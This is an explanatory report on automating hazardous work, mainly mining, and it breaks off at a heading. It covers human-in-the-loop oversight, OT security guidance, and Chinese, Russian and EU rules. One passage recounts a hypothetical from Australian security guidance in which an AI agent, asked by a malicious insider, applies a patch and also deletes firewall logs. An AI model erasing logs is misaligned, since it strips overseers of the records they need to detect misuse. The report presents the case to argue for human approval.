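# Taking People Out of Dangerous Automated Processes: Safety, Information Security and Accountability

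## What it means to take people out of a dangerous process

Automation lets organisations take people out of work that can kill or injure them, such as mining, driving and running hazardous plant. People can leave the place where the hazard is, or they can stop making the decisions that control it. Many modern workplaces combine the two.

At Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi iron ore mine in Western Australia, more than fifty driverless trucks, each able to haul 300 tonnes, follow pre-defined courses. Their controllers sit in Perth, about 1,500 km to the south. According to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, there is about one controller for every 25 trucks, and the same centre oversees more than 360 driverless trucks across Rio Tinto's mines in the region, nearly 40 autonomous drills and a mostly autonomous railway. A collision can no longer hurt the driver of one of these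 trucks, because the cab is empty. The truck's own equipment steers and brakes while the controllers watch.

### Danger and decision

*Removal from the danger* means a person is no longer where the process can hurt them, though they may still control it from elsewhere. *Removal from the decision* means the machine chooses and acts without a person approving each action. Either can happen without the other, which gives four combinations.

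| | A person decides | The machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| **People within reach of the hazard** | Driver in the cab | Automatic emergency stop beside workers |
| **People out of its reach** | Remotely driven machine | Driverless truck |

Greater Nammuldi still has a handful of ordinary trucks, in a separate part of the mine, whose drivers both face the hazard and control it. *Rock-Breaker Automation*, by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes an example of remote driving. An operator in Perth used a rock-breaker, a powered hammer that smashes oversized boulders, at Rio Tinto's West Angelas mine more than 1,000 km away. The operator was safe from flying rock but still controlled the hammer.

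The combination people most easily overlook is the automatic stop, where a person is within reach of a machine but takes no part in stopping it. When the BBC's reporter toured Greater Nammuldi in a company car, a high-accuracy GPS unit showed the car's position to the mine's traffic system, and driverless trucks slowed or stopped as necessary to keep their distance. The people in the car took no part in the braking, although every vehicle has a red emergency button that can stop the system. Automatic stopping can fail. Shane Roulstone, who co-ordinates an alliance representing mine workers in the region, told the BBC that workers were repairing the front end of a broken-down train when an autonomous train approached and ran into the back of it. They got out before the impact.

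The distinction matters because a good argument for taking people out of the cab may not justify taking them out of the decisions, and vice versa. Rio Tinto gives safety as its biggest reason for automating, because people drive heavy machinery unpredictably and get tired. An empty cab protects the driver from a crash whether a remote driver steers or a controller only watches. But a tired remote driver in Perth can still make a bad turn, and only taking people out of the driving decisions removes that risk. It also lets one person oversee more trucks, since a remote driver handles one at a time while a controller can watch 25. Rio Tinto estimates that it has gained about 15% in productivity, partly because trucks run through breaks and shift changes. An organisation that sets out to protect its drivers therefore also has a financial reason to give up human control.

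Taking people out of danger is also a matter of degree. Exposure is the number of hours people spend where a hazard can reach them, and driverless trucks cut those hours mainly for drivers. Collision risk is markedly lower than with manual trucks, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), but around 400 people are on site at Greater Nammuldi at any one time. Factory robots also leave some workers exposed. *Prospects for Improving Labor and Labor Protection Legislation* (Chernykh and Vorontsov, 2024) cites research showing that many accidents at robotic workstations happen during programming, maintenance, testing or set-up, when a worker temporarily steps into the robot's space.

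### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe the human role by its place in a control loop, the cycle in which a system senses, acts and senses again. A person *in the loop* approves each action before the machine takes it. A person *on the loop* watches and can intervene, and a person *out of the loop* does neither. The controllers in Perth are on the loop as remote supervisors, people who watch one or more machines from a distance and whose job includes stepping in.

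These labels fit single decisions better than whole workplaces. Before the reporter's car could enter the autonomous zone, a controller confirmed over the radio that it was visible in the traffic system, so a person was in the loop for admission. For routine driving, the controllers are on the loop. If a rock falls off one truck and the next truck's sensors detect it, the second truck stops without anyone's approval, and probably before anyone in Perth could have intervened. People are then effectively out of the loop. Anyone who promises "a human in the loop" should specify which decision they mean.

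Even specialists use these terms loosely. In CSIRO's *Digital twins*, Craig James, who runs a remote management centre at CSIRO, applies the phrase "human-in-the loop-automation" to remote operations in general because, he says, people are more creative and respond better to exceptional circumstances. By the stricter definition, many of the people in those operations are on the loop. The difference is large, because someone who must approve each action has to look at it, while someone who watches has to notice unprompted that an action is wrong.

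### Written rules and learned behaviour

A machine can make decisions without being intelligent. In fixed automation, engineers write the rules beforehand, such as "apply the brake if the radar detects an object within a set distance". In machine learning, engineers supply many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal values until its outputs fit the examples, so nobody has written down the rule the program follows.

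*On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), the presidential decree that approved Russia's national AI strategy, briefly draws this contrast. It traces decision-support software back to the expert systems of the 1950s, for which people spelled out what to do under each condition. Machine-learning systems form their own rules from data, "without the prior human compilation of a list of possible solutions".

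Engineers have to check the two kinds of system very differently. They can read a written rule, work out what it will do on a wet road, and look for the faulty line after an accident. A neural network, the most common product of machine learning, is a great mass of numbers that they can't read this way, so they have to test it instead, and they can only test the conditions they think of. The strategy acknowledges that neural networks are extremely hard to interpret, but presents this as a cause of low trust that might hold back adoption. The same paragraph of the Russian original, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019), notes that a person may doubt a network's results and overturn them. This may well be an obstacle for a marketing system, but when a system controls a hazard, a person's power to overturn a bad result is also a safeguard.

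People can often be taken out of danger without machine learning. Rio Tinto began introducing autonomy to its Pilbara mines in the late 2000s, before the deep-learning boom, and fixed rules are enough to keep a truck on a set course and stop it when something blocks the way. Learning matters more in places that can't be fenced off or mapped as thoroughly, such as public roads. In *Cognitive automation*, a summary for the European Union's workplace-safety agency, Rosen, Donoghue and colleagues (2022) write that AI in self-driving vehicles mainly takes over the driver's perception, and its analysis then triggers a physical response such as braking.

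### Safety and security of the equipment

The computers that run the trucks and drills are part of *operational technology* (OT), the computers and networks that control physical equipment, as opposed to office systems such as payroll. Two disciplines with easily confused names look after OT.

*Functional safety* is the part of physical safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. It includes a brake that must engage when a sensor detects a car, but not an earth bank beside a haul road, which protects people without such equipment. *Information security* means keeping information and systems confidential, unaltered and available. Confidentiality is often the chief worry in an office, but on a haul road it matters more that information and systems are unaltered and available. If an intruder falsified the position of the reporter's car, the traffic system would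 keep trucks away from the wrong patch of road, even if every brake worked perfectly. The trucks' lasers and radars would then be the second line of defence, since they detect obstacles directly.

Hazardous plants often also have a *protection system*, separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when the ordinary control system fails. In a chemical plant, it might be a pressure sensor wired directly to a shut-off valve, so that the valve closes even if the control computer has crashed. The separation is essential because a single fault or intruder could otherwise disable both systems.

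A *safe state* is a condition in which the process cannot hurt anyone. A haul truck can usually reach one by stopping, so being too cautious does little harm. The reporter saw a couple of trucks stop for just a rough road, which lost some time. Stopping is not always possible or safe in other processes. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, and a stationary vehicle is safe only if nothing runs into it, as the crew repairing that train learned. The harder it is to reach a safe state, the more safety depends on the person or system making the next decision.

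### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose the repair crew had not got out in time. People might then ask "who is responsible?" and mean any of three things.

*Moral responsibility* concerns whether a controller, a manager or a designer deserves blame for something they did. Some philosophers hold that when a machine made the choice, there may be nobody it is fair to blame, and they call this a responsibility gap. *Accountability* is the duty to explain what happened and to bear the consequences, and a company can owe an explanation for an accident that was nobody's fault. *Liability* is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to accept a penalty for it. Under *strict liability*, that duty does not depend on proof of fault, so a firm may have to pay for harm it took every reasonable care to avoid.

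Russian rules illustrate all three. A set of non-binding principles from October 2021, summarised by the law firm Hogan Lovells, holds that humans are always responsible for the consequences of using AI systems, but it attaches no procedure or payment to that responsibility. For firms testing digital technology under Russia's "experimental legal regimes", which relax ordinary rules for trials, there is a commission to review cases of harm caused by AI, which is a means of accountability. Since 5 January 2025, these firms have also had to carry insurance for harm to other people's life, health or property, which provides money to cover liability. The legal information service Garant reported both measures on a news page titled *A special recording procedure for certain securities will be in effect* (2025).

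### The clause in Russia's AI strategy

The 2019 strategy also gives this idea an official wording. Paragraph 21 lists ways AI can make businesses more efficient. Item (d), on employee safety, includes "the reduction of the level of direct human participation in processes" that carry a heightened risk to life and health. The item describes a benefit and imposes no duty on employers.

The clause's wording also fits both kinds of removal. Under a heading about employee safety, "direct participation" most naturally means physical presence, so a remotely driven rock-breaker would fully satisfy the clause. But someone who only watches a screen participates less directly than someone who steers from one, so a reader could equally take the clause as support for removing people from the decision. The idea of using machines to keep people out of danger also appears outside Russia. Chernykh and Vorontsov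 point to a European Parliament resolution of February 2017, which held that robots could spare people from work that threatens life and health, such as cleaning up toxic contamination.

It is less clear whether the clause is still in force. Decree 124 amended the strategy on 15 February 2024 and took effect the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. The state news agency TASS put the changes at around 40 pages. They included new definitions, among them "large generative models", according to DataGuidance's *Russia*. The amended text of paragraph 24 in *Правовое регулирование ИИ* ("Legal Regulation of AI") makes "trusted" AI mandatory wherever its use could damage Russia's security. These sources do not establish whether paragraph 21(d) survived, so the clause can safely be cited only as the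 2019 wording. The strategy itself is still in use. *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry*, a briefing by the law firm KKMP, links a presidential instruction for a national plan on generative AI to one of the strategy's targets for 2030.

### Three views and four disputes

There are three views on how far people should withdraw from dangerous work. The first is that they should leave it wherever a machine can do it. Chernykh and Vorontsov come close to this when they argue that the main aim of robotisation should be to take over physically hard, injury-prone and hard-to-reach work, ahead of cutting costs. The second view keeps a person in charge of safety decisions, wherever that person sits. This is the traditional practice, but *On the Issues of Ensuring Occupational Safety when Using Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Dobroborskiy and Medres, 2025) suggests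 that it was justified partly by the limited abilities of earlier machines. The third view allows machines to act alone, but only within limits that someone has tested. Supporters of these views disagree about whether fewer people are hurt once machines take over, and about whether a remote supervisor can catch a machine's errors, given the over-reliance and loss of skill that Rosen and colleagues warn of. They also disagree about whether AI adds to the information-security risk, since it can be both a target and an instrument of cyberattacks, and about who should answer for the harm when a machine made the decision.

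## The case for taking people out

People who want workers out of dangerous jobs wherever a machine can do them begin with a ranking that safety engineers already use. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US government's research institute for workplace safety, lists protective measures in order of general effectiveness:

1. Elimination: remove the hazard at its source.
2. Substitution: replace it with something safer.
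3. Engineering controls: keep the hazard from reaching people, for example with a barrier or ventilation.
4. Administrative controls: change how people work, through training, rest breaks or limits on access.
5. Personal protective equipment: give people respirators, hard hats and the like.

The first three rank higher because they work "without significant human interaction". Workers must wear a respirator properly all day for it to protect them, but a barrier protects them even when they are tired, new or in a hurry. Safety+Health's *The Hierarchy of Controls* applies the same thinking to a worker who takes a sample, and raises the question of whether anyone had checked that a person needed to take it.

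By NIOSH's definitions, a driverless truck is closer to an engineering control than to elimination. It nearly eliminates the hazard for the driver, but everyone still in the pit is exposed to a loaded, moving truck. An engineering control still ranks above training drivers to take care. The hierarchy of controls ranks ways to reduce exposure and doesn't address who should make the decisions.

### Tired drivers, fast machines and slow diseases

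Haul trucks were involved in 12 of the 55 deaths in US mines in 2017 and 2018, according to NIOSH's *Haul Truck Research Roadmap Report 2020* (2020). The report also cites an analysis of 152 earlier deaths, 42% of which involved loss of control of the truck, for example through speeding, reversing over a drop or drowsiness. The driving is monotonous, the roads are rough, and the driver can't see much of the ground around the truck. Training and rest breaks help, but they are near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls, and automating the driving removes the risk of a drowsy driver.

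NIOSH also warns that poor policies and procedures often contribute to operator error. This weakens the claim that machines drive better, but it hardly affects the case for taking drivers out of the cab. If a badly built road sends a driverless truck over an edge, the company loses a truck, but no driver dies.

Reaction time is a good reason for automating the decision to brake but not for removing the driver from the truck, since automatic braking has the same advantage with someone at the wheel. The Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table, a group of large mining companies, sorts vehicle controls by how quickly they act, in a model that NIOSH reproduces. Mine design works over years, training over days, cameras and mirrors within minutes, warning alerts within seconds, and automatic slowing or stopping within milliseconds. At 40 km/h, a truck covers about 11 metres a second. A driver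 who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 17 metres before touching the brake, while a system that reacts in a tenth of a second starts braking after about one metre.

Accidents are only part of the harm. Coal and rock dust scars the lungs, diesel exhaust can cause lung cancer, and years of jolting in a driver's seat can damage the back. The reporter Iris Deng describes miners working underground amid dust, sweat and the noise of the cutting machines. *Robots revolutionizing risky mining operations* (Li, Yuan and Zhu, 2025) reports that Fu Qiang spent a decade in what he calls "dusty cabins" at the Heidaigou open-pit mine in northern China, and now works a 700-tonne shovel with a joystick from an office. The trucks he loads are driverless, but he still controls the shovel.

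This may be the hardest of the arguments to answer, because the damage builds up with the hours and doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. The argument holds even if the machine makes no better decisions than a person. Regulators can limit the dose instead, as the US does with diesel particulates in underground coal mines, but someone who works elsewhere breathes none of the exhaust. The US mine regulator removed some of those provisions as outdated in June 2026, according to AIHA's *MSHA Removes Requirements It Says Are Outdated, Not Applicable* (2026).

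Robots can also go where nobody should. After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the plant's operator sent robots into parts of the reactor buildings that were too radioactive for people. Bomb-disposal teams send remote-controlled vehicles up to unexploded munitions, and fire crews can send them into burning plants that may explode. The alternative is often to do nothing or to risk a rescuer's life, so even a clumsy robot can be an improvement. *Intelligent mining rescue robots and their key technologies* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots that assist or replace rescue teams in mine disasters. People still do this work too. Rescuers at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi province searched underground for more than ten hours in May 2026, according to a photo caption in *China to accelerate AI, robot use in high-risk coal mines* (Zhang, 2026). A remotely driven robot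 would be enough to keep rescuers out, as long as the radio link keeps working.

### Counting who is left

An organisation's safety gain depends on who remains on site. Consider a hypothetical site where 100 people each work 2,000 hours a year and one person dies for every 10 million hours worked. That rate implies 0.02 expected deaths a year, or one every 50 years. If machines replace 80 of the workers, expected deaths fall by 80%, to 0.004 a year.

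But machines need repairs, so suppose the company also hires ten maintenance workers, who climb into the machinery and face three times the risk per hour.

| | Hours a year | Deaths per 10 million hours | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before:** 100 workers | 200,000 | 1 | 0.020 |
| **After:** 20 remaining workers | 40,000 | 1 | 0.004 |
| **After:** 10 maintenance workers | 20,000 | 3 | 0.006 |
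| **After:** everyone on site | 60,000 | 1.7 | 0.010 |

Expected deaths have halved, which is a gain but well short of 80%. Most of the remaining risk falls on the ten people who do the repairs. If the machines needed 27 repair workers, there would be no gain. The threefold risk is an invented figure, but the pattern is plausible because Chernykh and Vorontsov describe accidents during maintenance and set-up at robotic workstations.

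Regulators often measure safety by injuries per hour worked, which can mislead here. For example, the US Department of Labor's *all-injury rate for mining industry reached historic low in 2025* gives 1.74 injuries per 200,000 hours. By that kind of measure, the automated site has become more dangerous, going from one death per 10 million hours to one per 6 million, even though half as many people die.

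Officials in Shanxi, China's coal heartland, reported that some pilot projects had cut the staff in dangerous tasks by 60% and the accident rate by 10%, according to China Daily's *Robots to take over dangerous jobs in China's coal hub Shanxi* (2020). The article does not define the accident rate. If it is per hour worked, total accidents probably fell by much more than 10%. If it is per mine or per tonne of coal, the remaining workers still faced most of the danger.

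The order in which jobs are automated also matters. If ten of the 100 workers had jobs five times as deadly as the rest, removing only those ten would cut expected deaths by more than a third.

### China's replacement policy

China has made taking people out of dangerous work a national policy, above all in coal mining. In 2015 Yang Dongliang, then head of the State Administration of Work Safety, told reporters of a dream in which robots had replaced all the country's coal miners. He called AI-equipped coal-digging machines the "fundamental cure" for mining deaths (Chen, 2015, *China's work safety boss dreams of 'robots' replacing miners*). The slogan today is "replacing workers with mechanization and reducing personnel through automation" (SMM, 2026, *Shanxi Promotes Non-Coal Mine Infrastructure Construction*).

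In April 2024, seven ministries and agencies set the main targets in their *Guiding Opinions* on intelligent mines (2024). By 2026, robots or smart equipment were to do the work of at least 30% of dangerous and heavy posts in coal mines and 20% in other mines, with at least 10% fewer people underground. The target for 2030 is mining with few people or none. The *Guiding Opinions* also encourage companies to plan the change trade by trade and post by post, and to replace every post they can, which is almost word for word the first of the three views.

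Industry observers told Zhang that the priorities include tunnelling, inspection, roof support, blasting and rescue. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, also named patrols in deep shafts at 50°C and checks for gas leaks.

The policy combines the two kinds of removal. The ministries want operators to control work at the coal face, the wall of coal that the machines cut, from a distance. In the same passage, they ask for mining systems that make decisions and run by themselves. The dangers of the coal face are an excellent reason for remote control, but they aren't enough to justify autonomous systems.

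More rules followed in 2025 and 2026:

- In September 2025 the National Mine Safety Administration approved a catalogue of mining robots for companies and universities to develop, according to GMT8 Press' *Key Research and Development Catalogue for Intelligent Mining Robots* (2025).
- In December 2025 it offered extra points in safety assessments to coal mines with automated faces in normal operation, as GMT8 Press' *The State Administration of Work Safety has announced incentive policies* (2025) reports.
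- Revised Coal Mine Safety Regulations took effect on 1 February 2026, with 56 new articles and 353 substantive changes. They absorb new technology, but the requirements that officials stressed concern gas, flooding, fire and rock bursts, according to Guo (2025), in *New Coal Mine Safety Regulations to Take Effect Next Year*.
- In August 2026 the government published its coal industry plan for 2026–30. It gives priority to automating mines with severe natural hazards or a record of serious accidents, and promotes robots for dangerous and heavy posts.
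- A draft revision of the Mine Safety Law (2026), not yet in force, encourages companies to automate so that fewer people work in mines and for shorter periods.

Officials say the policy is working. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 China had over 4,000 driverless mining trucks and 1,066 "intelligent" coal mines, which held more than 65% of the country's coal capacity. The target for 2030 is 75%. According to GMT8 Press' *Good news came from the intelligent construction of coal mines* (2026), the National Energy Administration credits the programme with cutting labour and improving safety and efficiency. The regulator also reports fewer mining deaths in 2025, though a national total can't show how much of the fall came from automation.

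The capacity figures count mines and tonnes, but the exposure calculation requires numbers of people and hours. A headcount figure is available for one mine, Hongliulin in Shaanxi province. Huawei, which supplied the technology, says machines run from the surface have cut the number of workers underground there by 18%, as reported in *China automating mines to improve safety as coal output grows* (Hayley, 2023). The term "unmanned" can also mislead. *Robotic coal mining technology* (Ge, 2018) counted more than 70 unmanned coal faces in China, but its example, at the Xiegou mine, had six workers for remote monitoring and control.

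Some of the doubts come from inside the programme. In a draft notice, Xinjiang's authorities called for faster replacement of people by robots, but admitted that key equipment was immature and warned mines against "face projects" built to satisfy inspectors. Chinese mining engineers write in *Common difficulties and technology upgrade path of coal mine intelligent construction* (2026) that the effort has reached an "intermediate bottleneck", partly because the systems don't run reliably enough. Unreliable robots still leave people exposed to danger, because miners have to work at the coal face when a robot is idle and repair crews have to go in when it breaks down.

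### Who answers for the machine

Someone still has to answer for the result when no person made the decision. Supporters of taking people out say the organisation running the machine can do this, as it already does for its other equipment. An organisation keeps records, has money to pay compensation and can change the machine or take it out of service, while a controller watching 25 trucks can do little of this.

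China's draft law is an example of how this could work. It gives the mining company the main responsibility for safety and makes the company's head, a term that includes whoever actually controls the firm, the first person answerable. The company keeps that responsibility even if it hires a contractor to run the whole mine. The drafters wrote this rule for contractors, but supporters can reasonably argue that a company shouldn't be able to shed its duty by delegating to a machine either. Guidelines from September 2026 also require state-owned coal groups to give board members oversight duties, according to Sxcoal's *China's safety regulator issues guidelines to strengthen work safety* (2026).

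Strict liability would strengthen this answer, but none of this settles whether any individual deserves moral blame.

### What the argument assumes

The case for taking people out assumes that automation brings smaller hazards than it removes. NIOSH applies the same condition to substitution and tells employers to compare the new risks with the original ones. In 2020, NIOSH researchers studying haul trucks worried that automation might create new exposures, especially where driverless and ordinary vehicles mix. They also noted that South Africa had made collision-avoidance systems compulsory in mines after minimal validation testing. Taking people out can also remove a safeguard. The Chinese draft gives workers at the scene the right to stop production and evacuate at the first signs of an accident, but at an unmanned face nobody is there to see those signs.

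It also assumes that the risk doesn't pass to outsiders. The hierarchy of controls and the calculation above deal only with workers, but a mine can also kill people who live nearby. The Chinese draft would address this by requiring companies to consult the affected public about a new mine's safety assessment and by banning new dams for mine waste where there are homes within a kilometre downstream.

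Even a tiny risk to outsiders can matter, because there may be many of them and they are exposed around the clock. Suppose 1,000 people live beside the invented site all year, and automation adds a risk to them of one death per billion hours of exposure, a hundredth of the risk to an ordinary worker there. That adds about 0.009 expected deaths a year, raising the total from 0.010 to 0.019, almost the 0.02 that the company started with.

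## The case for keeping a person in charge of safety decisions

A mine with no workers inside can still harm people who live nearby, and their safety depends on how well a person or an automated system runs the machines. Supporters of keeping a person in charge argue that a person should make the safety decisions, such as whether to restart a conveyor after a fault or override an alarm. Their argument can hold even if machines are better at routine work, as long as people add something when the routine breaks down.

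### What a person adds

Sensors measure what their designers thought worth measuring. A worker who walks past a pump can smell a leak or hear a bearing grinding, even if nobody fitted a sensor for either. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, therefore suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including their own senses.

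A person can also refuse a bad instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent, a program that plans and acts by itself, that installs software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. A technician might have asked why anyone wanted the logs gone, and a plant operator might refuse to start a machine with a fitter inside. People obey bad orders too, so this advantage depends on whether staff can refuse without losing their jobs.

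When automation fails, somebody has to run the plant by hand or shut it down, and an emergency plan for this protects people only if staff can carry it out. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the necessary skills, whereas staff who keep making decisions stay in practice. *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, a 2026 article by The IT Nerd, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The article takes this figure from an industry coalition's report. The figure doesn't show that AI caused the problem, and an hour of manual operation is easier to sustain than two days.

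Finally, investigators can ask a person for reasons. If a controller reopened a haul road too early, they can ask what she saw. Her account may be mistaken or self-serving, but they can check it against the records. With a neural network, they may have a complete log of what it did and still not know why. Researchers are developing tools to explain such systems, but CISA and its partners call it an open question whether these would be good enough for operational technology.

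### In charge from a distance

Most of these advantages remain when the person moves out of danger. The rock-breaker operator in Perth and the shovel operator at Heidaigou kept control of their machines after leaving the site. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists a similar arrangement for driverless cars, in which companies link their vehicles to remote operators who hold driving licences, receive monitoring information and have two-way communication.

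Operators notice less from a distance. Nobody in Perth can smell a leak in the Pilbara, for example. An organisation that moves its operators away has to either install more cameras, microphones and gas detectors, which pick up only what somebody thought to monitor, or send people in for inspections, which exposes them to the hazard again. The case for keeping a person in charge is compatible with removing people from danger, but it is somewhat weaker when that person is far away.

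### The joint guidance of December 2025

The fullest official statement of this view for industrial AI is the guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025. The nine agencies, from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, wrote it for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as water and power systems. BP and several security companies contributed. The guidance is voluntary.

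The agencies set out four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Staff should know how AI can go wrong, for example when conditions drift away from those in the training data, and should keep their manual skills.
2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** Owners should ask whether an established technology would do the job, protect their operating data, and make suppliers disclose any AI in their products.
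3. **Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks.** Owners should assign responsibilities and test AI away from the live plant before they rely on it.
4. **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** Operators should monitor the AI, log its decisions, and know how to bypass or replace it when it fails.

Under the fourth principle, the agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," and compare AI with the other tools people make to keep plants safe. The sentence therefore rules out blaming the AI, but it doesn't require an operator to approve every safety action. Automatic shut-off valves have long acted without approval, and the agencies don't object to them.

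They are much firmer about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because they can make up plausible but false information and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone. Developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers, which is undesirable in a safety system. A more reliable model would weaken the first objection, but engineers would still have trouble auditing its decisions.

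CISA and its partners are more permissive about other kinds of machine learning. In their example, a model reads data from a plant and recommends when to service the equipment. It can't change anything itself, and engineers can put its recommendations through their usual approval process. A model that directly influences control is riskier, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Where AI is rewriting the control logic, they suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor gives a different reading.

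The agencies say to "limit" active control, not forbid it, and they don't say how much is too much. The NSA (2025), one of the US partners, is a little more definite in its press release, where it tells owners to include a human in the loop for critical decisions.

The agencies also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to manual operation or traditional automation, and they want owners to set thresholds for switching. This only partly supports keeping a person in charge, because if a learned model starts giving strange outputs, control may pass to an older program with fixed rules. The operator's job in that case is to make sure the switch happens.

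The document's version history lists only the original release, but related publications have appeared since. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced that the US standards institute NIST would write a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. Its examples include both systems that alert human supervisors as conditions worsen and autonomous robots with fail-safe controllers, so the profile may allow machines to act alone in some cases.

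In May, six agencies that had all worked on the December guidance published the advice on AI agents that contains the firewall example. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Cybersecurity Dive quotes their call for human approval of actions "where the cost of error is high", such as system resets. The agencies wrote this for office-type IT, but a rule that keeps agents away from risky office tasks would be very unlikely to allow them to run a chemical reactor. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice about human approval in August, after an incident involving an agent. *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT*, a blog post by the security vendor Nozomi Networks, reports that NIST, the NSA and CISA have also released ten practices for "super intelligence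 incident readiness".

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty, though one that doesn't apply yet. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, suppliers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

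- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or press a stop button that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

An overseer doesn't generally have to approve each action, so a person on the loop can be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Article doesn't set how quickly an overseer must be able to act, but oversight would hardly be effective if the overseer could never stop the system in time.

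*Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, from Malta's data-protection regulator, the IDPC, describes two ways a system can count as high-risk. The first is through the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, these uses include serving as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water and gas. The second is through the product laws in Annex I, if the AI is a product or a product's safety component and an outside body has to assess it.

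The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I.

The amendments also redefine a safety component as a part whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Software that only makes a plant more efficient does not meet the first half of this definition, but it seems to meet the second if its failure could hurt someone.

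For dangerous workplaces, the change to machinery matters more than the delay. Article 14 will no longer apply directly to machinery, which includes factory robots. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the move "so concerning", because a failure of AI that protects workers can kill them. But the amending regulation requires the new rules to give a consistent level of protection, so whether workers lose protection depends on what the Commission writes.

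A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start to apply can keep selling identical units without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### Meaningful human control

A plant could satisfy a checklist of oversight powers and still have nobody in control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define what is missing. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control but hadn't settled what it meant. The two philosophers argue that a person can be in the loop without having it. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, for example, may have neither the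 information nor the options to control anything.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their actions. Roughly, a person must be able to recognise good reasons and act on them, and the way they make decisions must be their own. Someone overcome by a phobia fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these tests into two conditions for machines and the people around them.

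*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A good record doesn't prove this, because the system must also respond correctly if circumstances change. For example, one program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but it relied on snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

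*Tracing* means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who designs or uses the system and is in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

In an imaginary waterworks, a learned model sets the chlorine dose. Too little chlorine leaves germs in the water, and too much is harmful. An operator watches the readings from a distant control room, so nobody has to spend the day near the chlorine tanks. The main human concern is keeping the water safe to drink, which comes before saving money on chemicals.

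Suppose the river in the training data was dirty only after rain, and the model learned to raise the dose when it rained. It works perfectly for years. Then a sewer bursts upstream on a dry day, and the dose stays low. The model has failed the tracking condition all along, because it was responding to rain rather than dirt. The operator is part of the wider system that has to respond to dirt, so she could correct this. But she needs independent evidence, such as a laboratory test or a call from the sewer company, and the power to change the dose.

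Now suppose the supplier's engineers know the model was never trained on cases of pollution in dry weather, but assume the operator will deal with them. The operator knows the public will blame her if people fall ill, but believes the model can handle anything. No one person both understands the model's limits and feels responsible for the outcome, so the waterworks fails the tracing condition too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of a weapon and its commanders. Training the operator in the model's limits would fix the problem, and so would making one of the engineers answerable for how the waterworks uses it.

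After these repairs, the waterworks could pass both tests even though the operator is far away and approves no individual dose. This supports keeping people in charge from a distance more than it supports having a person in the loop for every decision. The system also needn't always follow the operator's wishes. If she tried to cut the dose to save money and the controls blocked the change, they might be tracking the reasons of the public-health authority, which matter more here.

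The conditions for meaningful human control are hard to measure. The theory doesn't specify whose reasons count or how reliably the system must respond to them, so somebody has to decide both for each context. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes a lack of methods for directly testing whether drivers and automated cars meet the standard. The researchers tried to address this by combining questionnaires with measurements of how people behaved while overtaking in a driving simulator.

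### Enough time to act

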